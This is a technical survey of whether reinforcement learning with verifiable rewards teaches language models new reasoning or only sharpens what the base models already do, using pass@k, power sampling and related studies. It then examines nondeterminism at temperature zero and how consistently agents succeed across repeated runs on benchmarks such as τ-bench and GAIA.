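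A misleading caption adds false information, so Zhao and colleagues' test measures how easily text can mislead a model and provides little evidence about paraphrases. Neither their study nor the one on theory of mind tests the same model on reworded questions before and after RLVR. Checkpoints from before and after that stage, such as those of Olmo 3, would allow a direct test. A researcher could sample several answers to each of several paraphrases at a fixed temperature, and check whether agreement between paraphrases rises as much as agreement between repeated samples of the same paraphrase. The questions would have to include some that no program can check, because the reward for correct answers could not have directly made the model's answers to those more consistent across wordings.

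## Many samples per problem: whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model right more often on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give solutions the base model already gave occasionally. If training only strengthens what the base model favoured, someone could forecast the trained model's answers by sampling the base model.

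### What many attempts measure

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance for one problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while a trained model always solves one and never solves the other:

| Attempts | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
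|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 52 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 99.997 | 50 |

The trained model is five times as accurate on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts. Equal increases in $p$ add less and less to $1-(1-p)^k$, so for a given average accuracy, pass@k is highest when a model has the same chance of success on every problem. Training that makes a model reliably right on some problems and reliably wrong on others can therefore raise its accuracy but lower its pass@k at large $k$.

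### Where base models catch up

In the best-known comparison, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 32B against versions trained with RLVR. They used six maths benchmarks and up to 1,024 samples per problem at temperature 0.6. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming problems and questions about images gave similar results.

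Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on competition maths problems. The table shows the percentage solved as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
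| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than one point. The next 300 steps added only three points at one attempt and lowered the score at 256 by more than four. Trained models sometimes outperform the base model even at large $k$. On MATH-500, models trained with each of six algorithms solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

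Lower token entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy at one attempt similar but made the score at 128 attempts much lower.

A more basic objection is that a model can reach the right number by luck. Answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that large-$k$ scores on such problems are misleading for this reason. A base model with more scattered answers gets more lucky hits than a trained model that repeats the same mistake.

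Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had reached correct answers by luck by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six clear cases, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but luck can't explain the programming results, since a program almost never passes a full set of tests by accident.

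*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports the objection with a larger check. It counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, which removed flawed solutions that had inflated the score of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Even so, the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting the problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of a model's samples are correct. With $\tau=0.5$, the base model in the two-problem example scores zero and the trained model scores 50%. This score tracks consistency more closely than pass@k does, because high accuracy on a problem implies a high mode share.

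### How probable the trained model's solutions were

To test whether the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues calculated their perplexity under the base model. For a reply of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

A reply's perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher if the tokens were less probable. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each of two AIME problems from both the base model and the trained model. Under the base model, the trained model's replies had low perplexities, similar to those of the base model's own most probable replies. The researchers concluded that all of the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

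Two problems can't support such a broad conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide the steps that matter. Suppose a reply of 1,000 tokens contains three decisive tokens, each with a probability of 0.001 under the base model. These three raise the perplexity by only about 2%, yet the base model would choose all three only once in a billion tries.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) recovered most of the accuracy gained from RLVR by changing a few of the base model's tokens. They trained the base version of Qwen3 4B with RLVR, then had the original base model solve 120 AIME problems, substituting the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the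 trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. The experiment doesn't show how improbable the substituted tokens were under the base model, since its second choice may be nearly as likely as its first.

### Sharpening without any training

If RLVR only sharpens, sampling from a sharpened base model should work about as well as RLVR. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Without any training, they raised the probability of each whole reply to the fourth power and sampled from the resulting distribution.

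This differs from a low temperature, which applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose a model's reply starts with X 40% of the time and can then end in only one way. It starts with Y 60% of the time and then has three equally likely endings, so each complete reply that starts with Y has a probability of 0.2. The weights of the two openings are:

| Method | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Share that starts with X |
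|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.25 | $0.4^4$ | $(0.2+0.2+0.2)^4$ | 16% |
| Fourth power of whole replies | $0.4^4$ | $0.2^4+0.2^4+0.2^4$ | 84% |

A low temperature favours Y because Y is the likelier first step. Raising the probabilities of whole replies to a power favours X because X leads to the likeliest complete reply. According to Karan and Du, this second method helps with reasoning because it avoids steps that look good at first but lead only to improbable continuations.

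Nobody can list every possible reply, so the sampling method is approximate. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, and rewrites everything after it. It then decides at random whether to keep the new version, with better odds if the base model assigns it a higher probability. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block. On MATH-500, this method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

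The results, in percent correct, were:

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
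| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of RLVR's gain on MATH-500, but lowering the temperature alone achieved 54% to 67% of it. Power sampling's wins over RLVR on HumanEval are less impressive because the RLVR models had trained only on maths. For Phi, RLVR barely helped in maths and made programming worse, so it was a weak baseline.

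Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from power sampling. Compared with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, it recovered only 18% to 27% of RLVR's gain on MATH-500 for three models, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME. The lower temperature of their baseline explains part of the difference, but even against low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's method recovered 61% and 70% of the remaining gain for the Qwen models.

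The AIME result may reflect a failure of the approximation rather than a limit of sharpening. Zhang and colleagues allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens but kept 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block had 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more rewrites. The share of AIME replies without a final answer also rose from 12% to 22%.

### Problems the base model did not solve

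The main argument against pure sharpening is that some trained models solve problems that the base model fails on every attempt. The usual example is ProRL (2025), a method for running reinforcement learning much longer. It relaxes the upper clipping limit, keeps a KL penalty, and periodically resets the penalty's reference model so training can continue without entropy collapse.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, compared ProRL models with their starting model problem by problem, using up to 16,384 samples per problem. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both solved 2,388. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96%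 of problems at the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

A model may be able to solve a problem that it never solves in a test. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that 256 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Chance also affects which problems count as solved. If two identical models each solve a problem once in 256 attempts on average, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them solves it in a test of 256 attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain ProRL's 48 gains against 175 losses.

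Cai and colleagues report a training method whose gains clearly exceed its losses. Under ordinary RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. The researchers therefore looked for problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 to 43 of them, and applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, five models together solved 226 of the 538 problems they had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. The average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

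The teacher's solutions make this weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperforms its base model at every $k$. The baselines are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues report 68% for its base version on AIME 2022 to 2025. If many replies reached the length limit or had no readable answer, the model may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

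*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence of a new ability. The researchers invented a small programming language based on an old puzzle game, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A 4B Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems of one type, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%. Ordinary RLVR also failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to a reward only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%.

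There were no teacher solutions here, and luck is a very unlikely explanation. However, the partial credit supplied extra information, and most problems have no such intermediate tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that RLVR can either sharpen or discover, depending on the task and the training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found similar differences between tasks and model sizes. On AIME, its 7B base model overtook the trained version at large $k$, but its 32B base model never did. On logic puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the base models could not.

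### Forecasting the trained model from the base model

Suppose a base model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The table shows three ways in which training could make it more consistent:

| Model | Usual answer | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A (60%) | 0.46 |
| After sharpening to the fourth power | A (94%) | 0.89 |
| After a strong reward for B, the correct answer | B (nearly 100%) | nearly 1 |
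| After learning a new method that gives D | D (nearly 100%) | nearly 1 |

Repeat agreement rises whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's answers, rewards a correct answer that the base model gave less often, or teaches the model something new, so the rise doesn't tell us which one occurred. In the first case, a forecaster can sample the base model and predict its most common answer. In the second, she also has to know which answer is correct. In the third, the base model's samples don't contain the answer.

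The middle case, where the base model's greedy answer is wrong but some of its samples are right, does occur. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding but correctly after RLVR. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its answers were correct. It needed no new ability to solve these problems, but its greedy answers would have wrongly predicted failure after training on every one. Because the problems were selected for this change, the result doesn't show how often it happens.

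Zhang and colleagues tested models on 120 hard problems from the AIME, taking 16 samples per problem. The base model's most common answer was correct on 20 problems, and the trained model's was correct on 31. The most common answer therefore changed on at least 11 problems. Some of these changes may be noise, because 16 samples don't reliably show which answer a model is most likely to give when it gives nine different ones.

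After RLVR, the model's openings also varied much less than its final answers. Among 16 solutions to a problem, the number of different openings fell from 15.6 in the base model to 3.2, while the number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in some other models, whose token entropy rose during RLVR while the entropy over final answers fell.

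## Repeated runs of deployed models and agents

Researchers who study training usually run open models on their own machines, where they control the software as well as the temperature. Customers of a hosted model share a server with other users and can get different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Many hosted models also work as agents, which use tools such as a browser or a database over many steps, so a small early difference can change the outcome of the whole task.

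### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

Computers round every number to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A model computes each token's score with many such sums.

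*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes differences between repeated runs to batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. When the batch is large, each processor core can work out a whole sum alone, but when it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split a sum between them and then combine the parts. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change the last digits of a model's token scores. The paper rejects the explanation engineers often give, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time.

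Such a change affects the reply only when two tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the end there were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, a mode share of 7.8% by exact text. But Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference didn't change the meaning, and the count of 80 doesn't show how many later differences did.

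The lab then rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slows generation. Qwen3 8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the same cause and describes adding the fix to SGLang, a program for serving models.

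With this fix, repeated runs at temperature zero agree perfectly, but only if the prompt, hardware and software are the same. The two tokens still have nearly equal probabilities, so a paraphrase could easily change which one is more likely.

### Small differences over a long task

If two runs of the same prompt have a one in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token, 10% of pairs will have diverged after 100 tokens, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Rounding differences therefore have many more chances to change the output during long reasoning and long tasks.

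Differences between an agent's runs can grow because its actions change its later inputs. A slightly different search query may return another web page, which becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.99 and the agent can't recover from a mistake. It completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Two attempts have the same result 98% of the time on a single step but only 52% of the time on the 50-step task, close to the 50% rate for two coin flips.

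Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, and steps differ in difficulty, so the length of a task alone predicts success poorly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks in five fields. Averaged over 14 models, agents succeeded at 59% of retail tasks, which took 4.4 actions on average, and 40% of hotel and travel tasks, which took 8.8. But the lowest success rate, 33%, was for car insurance tasks, which took 4.7 actions.

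### Two ways to score repeated runs

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will succeed eight times in a row with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The measure pass^k averages this over tasks. If $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks,

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

An agent with an average accuracy of 90% can have a pass^8 higher than 43%, however. If it always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is also 90%. For a given average accuracy, pass^k is lowest, and pass@k highest, when every task has the same success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats variation between runs separately from differences between tasks.

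Raising an observed success rate to the power $k$ would also overstate pass^k when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, this method estimates pass^3 as $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. A better estimate is the share of possible groups of three runs that contain only successes, which is four out of ten, or 0.40.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Their outcome consistency is

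$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

Since two runs of a task agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, this is just twice the average agreement minus one. For a single task, the measures compare as follows:

| Success rate | Two runs agree | Outcome consistency | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.64 | almost 0 |
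| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, even if it fails in a different way each time. With few runs, the measure also overstates the consistency of unpredictable agents. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but on average it will score 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three, because it will succeed or fail on every run of some tasks by chance.

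### Fifteen models from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web searches and work with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles an airline's customer requests. They used only the 26 verified τ-bench tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times in the original wording, and GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. Rabanser and colleagues also tested how agents coped with faulty tools and whether their stated confidence matched their success.

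Over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, an overall score that combined consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. These results come from the version published at ICML. An early preprint had an error in its outcome consistency calculation, so the range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, the researchers' post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, is out of date.

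Two versions of GPT-5 illustrate the pattern. On the verified τ-bench tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while the page for GPT-5.5 reports 79.5% and 0.829. Both pairs of figures fit three runs per task rather than the five in the paper. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 47 of 78 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 62, and the number of tasks with mixed results fell from six to five. The gain in consistency would then come from a single task, and a test this small could easily miss a real improvement.

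Larger models were more reliable overall on average, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. Among the six agents with the highest overall consistency in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, four had accuracies of 20% to 35% and outcome consistency between 0.64 and 0.72. The other two had accuracies of 71.5% and 74.7% and outcome consistency of 0.70 and 0.64, respectively.

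Results can vary between runs as much at 25% accuracy as at 75%, so the weaker agents' higher failure rate doesn't by itself explain their high consistency scores. But the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This hid part of the larger models' advantage on reworded arithmetic and could do the same on GAIA.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their consistency on τ-bench was not significantly better. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't set it for reasoning models, which ran at the providers' default settings. The extra randomness may make reasoning models look less consistent than they are. Because most of them are newer, it may also make the improvement over time look smaller than it was.

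Even at temperature zero, some of the variation between runs comes from outside the model being tested. Web pages can change between two attempts at a GAIA task, and the customer in τ-bench is a language model whose replies can vary. Agents' mix of actions was more consistent from run to run than the order in which they performed them. Different sequences of actions can lead to the same result, so this needn't make the outcome less consistent.

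Prompt robustness varied widely between models. Most of the strongest ones lost little accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased τ-bench tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA task can lead to a completely different search. Their robustness score is accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.872. A perfect score means only that average accuracy did not fall. Results on many individual tasks can still change, as they did for exam questions in *Brittlebench*.

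### Does capability make reliability measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more capable is enough to ensure consistency only if the models reach perfect accuracy. Below that level, they say, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

How much accuracy reveals depends on how high it is. The table shows the possible range of scores for 20 successes in a row. The minimum occurs when every task has the same success rate, and the maximum when the agent always passes or always fails each task:

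| Average accuracy | Minimum for 20 in a row | Maximum for 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.002% | 58% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will succeed 20 times in a row if that accuracy is 58%, but a good guide if it is 99.9%. The objection therefore also holds approximately when accuracy is slightly below 100%, but current agents are far less accurate than that on demanding tasks.

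Li and colleagues' business tasks provide a direct test, because they ran every model 20 times on each task. An attempt counted only if the agent left the company's records in the correct state, by whatever route. The last column is calculated from the two before it. It gives the chance that a task is one the model passes every time, given that it passed in one randomly chosen run:

| Model | One run (%) | All 20 runs (%) | Always passed, given one pass (%) |
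|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 | 21 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are almost equally accurate on a single run, but the number of tasks that Astra passes on every run is more than twice Kimi K3's. A single success is therefore good evidence that Astra will pass the same task again, but much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 will. Kimi K3's failures are spread over more tasks. On the tasks that each model doesn't always pass, Kimi K3 succeeds about 48% of the time and Astra about 22%. If the models ran at different temperatures, that could explain part of the gap.

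The result supports Rabanser and colleagues' reply, but greater capability can also bring a large gain in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, with the stronger Sol at finding the causes of faults in computer systems. Over three runs, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher for Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not others was 32% to 36% for Luna and 7% or 8% for Sol. Sol's main advantage was that it reliably solved cases that Luna solved only sometimes. Luna's accuracy with one agent program was 62%, 69% and 76% in the three runs, so a comparison of agent programs based on a single run could easily rank them wrongly.

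Other tests from 2026 found considerable variation in recent models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly and found that the share with varying results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only half passed every time. Average scores hardly changed between runs, however, because tasks that did worse on a repeat offset those that did better. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used 17 engineering programming tasks and reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for three successes in a row, at 78.8%.

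Low variation can also mean that an agent reliably fails. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested each model twice on 18 tasks that required rebuilding electronic circuits from experiments. GPT-6 Astra passed five of them both times, and seven when it had guidance about the circuit's function. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had very similar scores in their two runs, but only because both scores were close to zero. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents failed to make every decision correctly in all three attempts on any task of one type. The same failures recurred, so running these agents again would not have helped much.
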